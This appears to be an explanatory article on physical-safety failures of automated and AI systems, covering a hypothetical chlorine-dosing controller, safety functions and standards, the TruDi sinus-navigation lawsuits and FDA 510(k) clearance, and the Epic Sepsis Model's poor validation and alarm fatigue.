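# Physical-safety failures of AI and automated decisions in critical infrastructure and medicine

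## How an automated decision leads to physical harm

Physical-safety failures of AI are accidents in which an automated system's output, or lack of output, contributes to injury, death or equipment damage. They occur in medicine, where software guides surgeons, raises alarms about patients and doses insulin, and in critical infrastructure such as roads, power grids and water supplies. Some of these systems contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Others use only conventional software. Deliberate attacks are a separate subject. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety work, which keeps a system from harming its surroundings, from security work, which protects the system from hostile surroundings.

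A wrong output injures someone only when it has a physical effect. In infrastructure, that effect usually comes through operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. In medicine, it often comes through a clinician who acts on the output. In both fields, several steps lie between the error and the injury, and much of safety engineering consists of finding steps at which the error can be stopped.

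### One error in a waterworks

Utilities add chlorine to drinking water to control microbes. If they add too little, the microbes survive. Water with far too much can irritate the eyes and nose and cause stomach discomfort and anaemia, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Disinfectant Residual Monitoring*. The Missouri Department of Natural Resources' *Water Protection Program fact sheet* gives typical limits of at least 0.2 milligrams per litre in the pipes and at most 4.0.

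In a hypothetical town, an automatic controller sets the chlorine dose for the water supply, with a target of 1 mg per litre. Every five minutes, a probe measures the chlorine in the water leaving the treatment works, the controller calculates a dose, and a pump injects it. The water then travels through the mains for some hours before somebody fills a glass. The whole chain consists of sensing, decision, action, surroundings and person.

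If slime builds up on the chlorine probe, the probe might read 0.3 mg per litre when the true level is 1.0. The controller then calculates a larger dose, which would be correct if the reading were accurate. The extra chlorine hardly changes the reading because the slime is still there, so five minutes later the controller raises the dose again. By morning the pump is running at full capacity and water at 6 mg per litre is entering the mains. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis, describes such systems as feedback loops, in which a controller sends commands to equipment and gets measurements back. Automatic dosing depends on this loop, but here the loop turns a steady sensor error into a growing overdose.

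What happens next depends on conditions outside the plant. When demand is low overnight, the over-chlorinated water sits in the pipes near the plant. A storage tank might dilute it. Chlorine also decays as water ages, so people farther away may get water with a normal chlorine level.

The error can be stopped at each link, but the later it is caught, the more people will already have drunk the water. A second probe would reveal that the slimed one is misreading. At the decision step, a rule could halt the increases if an hour of rising doses has not raised the reading. A pump too small to raise the concentration above 4 mg per litre would make this overdose impossible, whatever the controller commands. A monitor further down the main can trigger a valve, and if all of these fail, the utility can telephone its customers.

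Errors can also start partway through the process. The controller may miscalculate even if the probe is clean, or the pump may jam open after receiving a correct command. Even when everything at the works is in order, a cracked pipe beyond the last probe can let in so much soil and bacteria that a normal dose is no longer enough.

Researchers are already developing such controllers. IJCAI's *Competitions and Challenges* (2025), the contest list of a large AI conference, includes the first AI for Drinking Water Chlorination Challenge. Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, used the same simulated network to develop neural networks that set doses at five stations from chlorine readings at 17 points and flow readings in two pipes. They worked in simulation because nobody can experiment on a live water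 supply. The standard simulator, EPANET, was too slow for training, so they did most of the training with a second neural network that imitates EPANET and checked the best controllers in EPANET itself. The training balanced four goals: keeping chlorine within safe bounds, cost, evenness across the network and smooth dosing. Infection risk was not one of them. The team measured it only at the end because contamination occurs at random in the simulation. This is reasonable for research, but operators of a working plant would want at least one limit that cannot be traded off against other goals.

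### Hazards and safety functions

Engineers enforce that kind of limit with a safety function, an action a system must perform to prevent or limit a hazard. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to injury or damage if conditions around it are unfavourable. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether the release kills anyone depends on the wind and the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't control. In the waterworks, the hazard is water above 4 mg per litre entering the mains. The slime on the probe is a cause of the hazard, and the sick resident is a loss. Analysts who list "slimed probe" as a hazard are likely to overlook the jammed pump, which produces the same dangerous water.

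Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to its standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2004) gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor that cuts the power in time provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to anything.

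The guide's other example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the safety function cuts power to the motor and applies a brake that stops the blade within one second. Engineers then decide how reliable the function must be, on a scale of four safety integrity levels. IEC counts everything the function needs, from the sensor to the brake, as part of the safety system, including any critical action by a human operator. A similar function for the waterworks might use a separate monitor to close the chlorine line within ten seconds of a reading above 3 mg per litre.

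Designers choose a safe state for a system to enter when something goes wrong. For the blade, that state is being at rest, but the waterworks has no equally good way to stop. Closing the chlorine line ends the overdose, but the plant then slowly begins to send out water without disinfectant. A fixed moderate dose that an operator sets by hand may be safer. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, recommends failsafes of this sort, which return a process to conventional automation or manual control. Stopping a car also leaves some risk, and how much depends on where the car has stopped. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a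 vehicle should reach when it cannot finish a trip.

### Informing, recommending, acting

The system's level of authority determines whether a person can stop an error before it reaches the pump. The same dosing model could show an operator the chlorine level it predicts for the next six hours, recommend a dose for the operator to approve, or run the pump itself. CISA's definition of AI distinguishes in nearly the same way between "predictions, recommendations, or decisions".

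A system that only informs or recommends can still injure people. The operator's check helps if the operator has time and an independent reason for doubt, but an operator who sees only the controller's screen has only the slimed probe's reading to go on. People also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. CISA adds that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they will need when it fails, and that false alarms make those who are still checking less attentive.

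When a system acts by itself, a problem can escalate before any operator is aware of it. CISA therefore advises limits on active control without a human in the loop. It also says that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

Designers can also divide authority task by task. In ISO's levels of driving automation, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the system handles its own fallback instead of relying on a person, within a limited set of conditions. The task of catching errors therefore moves from the driver to the system as the level rises, and a driver who is wrong about the current mode can leave an error uncaught.

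### Four ways to fail

The overdose was a wrong action. This category also includes errors of timing and duration, such as a correct dose that arrives hours late or a pump that runs too long, although Leveson and Thomas list timing and duration separately.

A missed action is the opposite case. For example, bacteria enter the network, the readings shift slightly, and the controller doesn't change the dose. Missed actions are easy to overlook afterwards because the logs show normal operation and the harm can look like something that would have happened anyway.

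A silent failure is worse than a missed action in one respect, because it affects every case until somebody notices, not just one case that a working system got wrong. For example, a controller's computer might freeze with the last good reading still on the screen. Leveson and Thomas discuss an aircraft's automatic brake controller, which the flight crew must disable if it malfunctions. The crew can do this only if they know it is malfunctioning, so the design has to include a signal that tells them.

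Finally, actions that are each correct can cause harm in combination. For example, five dosing stations could each measure low chlorine and add a sensible amount, but the doses could add up to a harmful level downstream. Leveson and Thomas describe a real case from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices worked, but they disabled all of the company's cars on moving ferries, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

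### Parts that break and parts that fall short

Nothing had broken in those rental cars, and the same can be true in fatal accidents. In September 1993 an Airbus A320, Lufthansa flight 2904, landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in flight, so the plane's software locked them until it had evidence that the plane was on the ground. Thomas (2018), in slides on the crash, writes that the software "operated exactly as designed" and gives its conditions as a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The crosswind put one side down first, and the wheels skimmed over the water without gripping. The wheel brakes stayed off for four seconds and the reversers for nine, by which point the aircraft was 1,525 metres down the 2,800-metre runway. It ran off the end, killing two people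 and seriously injuring 51.

Car makers have separate standards for malfunctions and for functions that work as intended but are not good enough. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, including worn-out hardware and software bugs, where the program departs from what its designers intended. ISO 21448 covers the second kind, such as an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and stops hard on a motorway. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a light detector that has lost sensitivity under the first standard, a healthy sensor in fog under the second, and a cracked lens that lets in moisture under both. ISO concedes that one could call every shortfall of the second kind a design fault, but it keeps the categories separate because the remedies differ. Engineers can replace a worn sensor or estimate how often it will fail, but to deal with fog they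 have to change the function or restrict where the car drives.

Learned components fail mostly by performing inadequately rather than by malfunctioning. A trained network has no parts that wear out, and no engineer wrote rules that a tester could compare with its behaviour. Its failures usually come from what the training data did or did not contain. This argument is based on how these components are made, not on a count of accidents, but ISO also identifies machine learning as a field where such shortfalls matter in particular. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that a perception module can be assessed under the malfunction standard without receiving any special safety rating, and then miss objects on the road even though its hardware and software are working correctly.

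A system's operating domain is the set of conditions engineers designed and tested it for, such as places, weather or types of patient. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Monsia and colleagues trained their model on a single layout of pipes, with incoming water containing 0.4 to 0.6 mg of chlorine per litre, so a new housing estate or well would shift the data. The operating domain and the training data need not match. A utility might declare its controller fit for all seasons when the training runs contained no hot summer, and the controller would then fail inside its declared domain. Khlaaf wants all AI developers to state an operating domain, arguing that nobody can assess the risks of a model that might be put to any use.

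Software can watch for distribution shift while a system runs. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) applied this to a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles that reads traffic signs. A monitor compares incoming images with the training images, and the vehicles fall back to a simpler form of cruise control if a statistical test finds that so large a difference would arise by chance less than 1 time in 100. Because such a monitor detects unfamiliar images rather than errors, it can trigger the fallback when the network is reading signs correctly and can miss mistakes on familiar images.

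### When the backup fails too

Engineers usually guard against an unreliable part by adding a second one. Suppose each of two chlorine probes is out of order one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both are out on the same day once in a million days. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both probes, such as a skipped cleaning, both fail together about once in ten thousand days, a hundred times as often. This is called common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition disables several supposedly separate parts or units at once.

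Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose lithium-ion battery maker had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had fans and valves to carry smoke away, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them. Copies of a single learned model are especially prone to this kind of shared failure. They all have the same gaps from the same training data, so adding more copies does not help.

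### Why conventional software belongs among the cases

After the Warsaw accident, investigators could identify a specific number, 6.3 tons, and Airbus could change it to 2 tons. Faults in conventional software can often be found and corrected this way. IEC (2022), an overview of functional safety, summarises a British study of 34 control-system incidents in chemical plants and machinery. The study traced 44% of them to the specification, the document that sets out what the system should do, and more than 60% to mistakes made before the system entered service. The sample is small and the technology is dated, but the study was able to assign causes, and the largest group had little to do with broken parts.

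Failures are usually harder to trace when they involve learned components. An investigator can establish that a neural network misclassified an image but may never find out why, because no line of code or threshold corresponds to the mistake. CISA lists this opacity among the risks of AI in operational technology because it makes errors hard to diagnose and correct, though it gives no figures on how often this has happened in investigations. The agency considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate in that setting. It advises logging the AI's inputs and outputs so that investigators at least have a record to examine after an accident.

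## A surgical navigation system and how the FDA clears AI medical devices

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery. It only provides information; the surgeon holds the instrument and decides where to push it. Two patients who had strokes have sued over it, alleging that machine learning added in 2021 made it unreliable. There is not yet enough public evidence to determine whether they are right. The case also shows in detail how medical AI reaches American hospitals, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the comparisons it used to clear TruDi for sale.

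### What the surgeon sees

Surgeons reach the sinuses through the nostrils with long, thin instruments, and much of what they must avoid lies behind bone. The TruDi navigation system shows them where the tip of an instrument is on a CT scan taken before the operation. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, launched the system in 2018. Surgeons completed the first operations with it on 16 April of that year, according to Hearing Review.

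According to the makers' FDA filings, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, a pad creates a magnetic field around the patient's head. The field induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and software calculates the tip's position from that current. The software must also match the patient's head to the scan. ENTtoday (2022), a publication for ear, nose and throat specialists, reports that the surgeon traces the patient's face with a tracked probe so that the software can align its contours with those on the scan. A sensor on the forehead corrects for head movement. The system updates the tip's location ten times a second. Its accuracy specification is 2 mm, but this is a root mean square, a kind of average, so single readings can be further out.

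A careless trace of the face or a slipped forehead sensor shifts every later reading, yet the icon on the screen looks just as precise as before. A few millimetres matter because the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, runs along the side wall of the sphenoid sinus, often behind very thin bone. If the icon shows the tip in the open sinus when it is actually against that wall, a surgeon who pushes forward can tear the artery. The patient may bleed heavily, or a clot may travel to the brain and cause a stroke. An upward error can send the instrument through the base of the skull, so that the fluid around the brain leaks out through the nose.

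Acclarent (2021) announced the AI software on 30 September 2021. The trade magazine MPO (2022) describes its two features. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the CT scan, and the system warns the surgeon when an instrument comes near one. TruPath draws the shortest valid path that doesn't cross bone. These features can introduce errors that the tracker can't. If TruSeg draws a boundary 3 mm from its true position, the warning may come too late, and a surgeon who has learned to rely on warnings may assume the instrument is at a safe distance because none has appeared.

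As MPO describes them, neither feature calculates the instrument's position. Most of the complaints are about instrument position, and a bad trace of the face could produce the same complaint with no learned component involved. The AI could still have contributed, because a software release can disturb functions that nobody meant to change, and a surgeon misled by a wrong label might well report that the system had shown the wrong place.

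### The reports and the lawsuits

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found that the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in about three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The later reports, which nobody has confirmed, describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries happened in operations where TruDi allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon reportedly punctured another's skull base, and two allegedly had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

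The two stroke patients are Erin Ralph, who had her operation in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough, who had hers in May 2023. Both sued in Texas. The same surgeon, Marc Dean, treated both women, and Acclarent had paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024. With only two cases, both involving the same surgeon and type of device, the strokes could be due to the surgeon's technique, the device or chance.

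Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. It also alleges that Dean had warned the company of unresolved problems. Reuters could not establish whether he had, and a court order keeps the supporting material from the public. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Acclarent measured, because an 80% overlap with an expert's outline of a small structure could be respectable, but missing one artery in five would be alarming.

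Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. The 2020 clearance summary, also on Innolitics, supports this by naming Biosense Webster (Israel) as the physical manufacturer.

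The courts have not ruled on the AI. Before suing, Ralph asked a judge to make Acclarent answer questions under oath, and the judge agreed. The Fort Worth appeals court overturned that order in June 2024. It held in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) that she had not shown why the questioning had to happen before a lawsuit. According to the opinion, her petition gave three possible causes: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves during surgery, and a defective device. Her lawyer said that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery, and that the nerve monitoring seemed to have worked. He also mentioned a voluntary recall that came with little explanation. Ralph then sued in Dallas County, where she filed a motion in January 2025 to compel Dean to hand over evidence, according to the AI Incident Database's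 *Incident 1436* (2026). Both suits were still in progress when Reuters published.

### Why a rise in reports proves little

The FDA warns against drawing firm conclusions from these reports and says they cannot be used alone to assign blame. They often lack detail, and several may describe the same incident. They also don't include how many operations surgeons performed, which is needed to calculate a rate.

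Suppose, with invented figures, that surgeons used TruDi in 4,000 operations before the change and 50,000 after it. Eight reports before and 100 after would both work out to 2 per 1,000 operations, so wider use would explain the whole rise in reports. If there were only 10,000 later operations, the rate would have risen fivefold, to 10 per 1,000. If there were 100,000, it would have halved, to 1 per 1,000.

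Even a fivefold rise in the rate would not prove that the device got worse. If 20 of every 1,000 operations had some problem throughout, there would be 80 problems in the first 4,000 operations and 200 in the next 10,000. If hospital staff reported a tenth of the early problems but half of the later ones, perhaps because a new feature made them more watchful, the FDA would receive 8 reports and then 100, or 2 and then 10 per 1,000 operations. Under-reporting can also hide a real deterioration.

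The wider collection of reports has the same weakness. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices in the FDA's list of AI products, and at least 115 of them mention software, algorithms or programming. In at least 16 reports, users complained that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed an abnormal rhythm or pause in one case. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or problems displaying the data. That may be right, but the company was judging its own product and declined to explain each incident fully.

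To establish the cause of a single injury, an investigator would need the labelled scan, the recorded positions of the instrument, any warnings, the software version and a scan from after the operation that shows the injury. If the system recorded the tip in the open sinus when it was actually at the artery, the tracking or the alignment was wrong. If the recorded position was right but the label was wrong, the investigator would suspect the learned component. If both were right and a warning sounded, the investigator would examine how the surgeon used the system. Replaying the case on the older software would show whether the 2021 change made a difference. To assess the new software across many patients, investigators would compare injuries per 1,000 operations with and without it, among similar surgeons and patients.

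Some of that record may not exist. According to the clearance filings, the 2020 version did not support archiving patient data. The feature was new in the version that the FDA cleared in July 2023, about two months after Fernihough's operation.

### Clearance by resemblance

Getting a moderate-risk medical device cleared through the 510(k) route, named after a section of US law, is usually easier than getting a new drug approved, which requires clinical trials showing that the drug works. The device's maker must show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device needs the same intended use and either the same technology or a different one that raises no new questions of safety or effectiveness. Novel devices without a predicate go through the De Novo route, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval with clinical evidence.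 Some software that only supports clinicians' decisions falls outside device review.

Nearly all AI medical devices cleared by the FDA take the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 devices cleared up to 2023, 668 of them through 510(k). Randomised trials were reported for only six of the 691.

TruDi's history shows how a chain of predicates grows. The first clearance, in March 2018, covered procedures in the nose and sinuses, according to Innolitics' *Acclarent ENT Navigation System (K173628)*. In January 2020, the FDA cleared version 2, which extended the use to surgery at the base of the skull. Its makers compared it with the 2018 system and with a rival Fiagon system whose intended use already included skull-base procedures. In simulated use, version 2 was off by an average of 1.1 mm, compared with 0.63 mm for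 Acclarent's earlier system and 1.79 mm for Fiagon's. The evidence came from bench tests and cadavers and included no patient data.

Version 3 followed in 2023, with version 2 as its predicate. The makers' listed improvements included manual editing of the anatomical labels and a 3D view of the path to the target. They tested the tracker against a highly accurate robot, checked the software's functions and ran simulated procedures. These are sensible tests of a tracker, but the summary does not report how often the software labels an artery correctly, and the FDA accepted that clinical data was unnecessary.

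The AI features had been on sale for almost two years by then. A manufacturer that changes its software first decides for itself whether the change needs a new 510(k), and FDA clearance letters refer companies to guidance for that decision. The two TruDi summaries do not show whether the FDA reviewed the 2021 change separately. Acclarent's lawyers offered Ralph an affidavit on that question.

### Approving changes in advance

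Learned components make this problem more frequent because developers can retrain them whenever they have new data. A predetermined change control plan addresses it by letting the FDA approve changes in advance. The maker describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. If a change stays within the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it without another submission.

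For TruSeg, such a plan might allow retraining on images from new CT scanners. The retrained model might have to place the edge of the carotid artery within 1 mm of an expert's outline in 98% of 500 scans not used in training, and do no worse in patients who have had sinus surgery before. A model that passed could go to hospitals without a new clearance, but a feature for a different kind of operation would still need one.

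TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls* reports that the FDA finalised non-binding guidance on AI-enabled devices at the end of 2024. In February 2026 the agency authorised a plan with version 8.4 of CARTO 3, a heart navigation system from Biosense Webster, which also submitted TruDi's filings, according to an FDA (2026) record.

A plan of this kind is stricter than letting the manufacturer judge each update, because it sets the pass mark before the results are known. Its weakness is that the FDA reviews the test but not each result. If the 500 scans include few patients with unusual anatomy, a model can pass every time and still be wrong about those patients.

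### What recalls and trials reveal

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Reuters paraphrased this as twice the recall rate, which is easy to misread because the 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. Most of the devices (96.6%) had no recall in their first year. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a device with a recall number, so the 182 recalls are not 182 separate failures. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers.

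Many of these recalls probably had nothing to do with machine learning. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182, but 27 concerned physical or biochemical hazards. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and found that 12% of those combining software with hardware had been recalled, against 2% of standalone software. The most common type of problem reported for the recalled devices was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected.

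It is unclear whether a lack of clinical testing leads to recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in their raw figures, with recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The link became much weaker once they accounted for other features, including hardware and the problems users had reported. For devices with missing information about clinical studies, they estimated a recall risk 1.39 times as high, with a range of 0.84 to 3.52, which is consistent with no effect.

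A low recall rate doesn't show that patients benefit, and few makers have tried to find out. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 2025 and found them for 34. Three devices had been tested on what the review calls patient-centred outcomes, such as death, serious illness or return to hospital. Most of the other trials measured accuracy or a similar stand-in. A trial of TruDi on patient outcomes would count the patients who leave the operating theatre with an injured artery, rather than measure the tracker's error in millimetres.

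The true number of tested devices may be higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues relied on public registries and on trial links in FDA documents, so they could have missed companies' internal studies and unregistered trials. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the gap may partly reflect American device regulation in general. The picture is less bleak if weaker evidence is included. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that about half of AI devices had some clinical performance study when the FDA authorised them, although most of the studies looked back at existing data.

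### How much an earlier device can vouch for

For a magnetic tracker, the 510(k) route makes sense. Surgeons had used such systems for years, the physics had not changed, and a robot can measure a tracker's error better than a trial can. Requiring a full trial for sturdier cables or a new touchpad, two of the changes in version 3, would delay improvements for no clear gain in safety. The FDA took 149 days to clear version 2, according to the database entry *K192397*, and four weeks to clear version 3. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want far more trials, concede that software can be obsolete by the time its trial ends.

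Trials are also poor at detecting rare injuries. Suppose one sinus operation in 1,000 injures the carotid artery and a new feature doubles that risk. A trial would need roughly 23,500 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance. A trial of 2,000 would be useful for common outcomes, but on average there would be only about one carotid injury in one group and two in the other. Detecting harm this rare requires monitoring after sale, with usable records and a count of operations.

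The argument from long use is much weaker for the learned component, because years of safe tracking provide no evidence that a model can find an artery on a scan. Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers of AI devices satisfy the rules by citing predecessors that had no AI, and that the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task". Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring tests on patients before clearance or issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option would keep most of the speed, and it suits a feature like TruSeg because hospitals could check its labels against experts' outlines within months.

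Any such scheme needs people to review the data. Agency insiders told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA unit that assessed these devices were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting.

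## A sepsis alarm and the clinicians who were meant to check it

A surgeon using TruDi looks at its screen throughout the operation. A sepsis alarm scans the records of every patient in a hospital in the background and alerts a clinician when a patient may be getting dangerously ill. The clinician then examines the patient and decides what to do. This check can catch a false alarm, but it doesn't help patients the system fails to flag.

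Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, put adult hospital stays for sepsis in the United States at 1.7 million a year. They also cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* gives a larger effect, an 8% loss of survival per hour. These estimates come mostly from comparing patients who happened to be treated sooner with those treated later, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Early sepsis is hard to recognise because it can cause fever and a fast heartbeat, as many other illnesses do.

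### How the Epic Sepsis Model scored patients

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals, and in 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside that software. The model was a logistic regression, a simple kind of learned model. Training gives each item in the record, such as a temperature or a laboratory result, a weight that reflects how strongly it was associated with sepsis in past patients. The software combines the weighted items into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. An alert appears if the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms.

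The model's inputs included orders for antibiotics. When a doctor who already suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the doctor learns nothing new from the resulting alert. According to HealthITAnalytics, a University of Michigan team tested the model using only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test that doctors request when they suspect a serious infection. Its accuracy was about 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said the model's data probably included signs of the clinicians' own suspicion. A model like this can look accurate on old records but be of little use to a clinician who hasn't yet thought of sepsis.

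### The 2021 validation

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called its first independent validation. They compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The team counted a score of 6 or more as an alert because their own hospital used that threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested.

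The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, although it generated alerts for 18% of all patients. It flagged sepsis in only 183 patients whose clinicians had not given them antibiotics in time. These patients, whom an alarm could have helped most, made up 7% of the sepsis cases.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* compares the model's area under the curve (AUC) with Epic's own figures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation and earlier studies with its customers.

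Epic replied that the analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that a higher one would be better for doctors and nurses on the wards. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the 1,709 missed cases and would probably have missed more.

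Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits, they counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases.

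The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the same version in two county emergency departments in Texas. It caught 14.7% of cases, and half of its alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

### Why most alarms were false

Three of the Michigan figures are enough to work out what a hospital would see. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, was 33%. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly leaves alone, was 83%. Prevalence, the share of patients who have sepsis, was 7%. For 1,000 admissions, this gives:

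| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |

Of the 181 patients with an alert, 23 (about 13%) have sepsis. The published figure is 12%, and the difference comes from rounding. In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p*, the share of patients with an alert who have sepsis is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

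Most alarms are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 13 to 1. At the model's specificity of 83%, 158 of the 930 patients without sepsis trigger an alert. Even if the model caught all 70 cases of sepsis, 158 of its 228 alerts would still be false. Raising specificity to 95% while still catching only a third of cases would raise the share of true alerts slightly more, to about 33%. Using the original model on a ward where 20% of patients have sepsis would also bring the share to about 33%.

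About 95% of the patients without an alert did not have sepsis, but neither did 93% of all patients. A nurse therefore learned almost nothing from the absence of an alert.

### Alarm fatigue

A nurse who goes to seven patients without sepsis for every one who has it will tend to respond more slowly, or stop responding. Because of this alarm fatigue, nurses can miss a patient whom the model correctly flagged. The table also understates the workload, because it counts each patient once and the model can alert repeatedly for the same person.

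The number of alerts can also change when nobody has changed the software. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts as COVID-19 arrived. From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan turned its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The increase may have been due to distribution shift, since the developers had trained the model before COVID-19 existed. Or the remaining patients may have been sicker, and the alerts no less accurate than before. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, but either way a ward short of nurses would have struggled with the extra alerts.

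### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

The new version performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had retrained it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model running silently on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14%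 of those flagged by the original.

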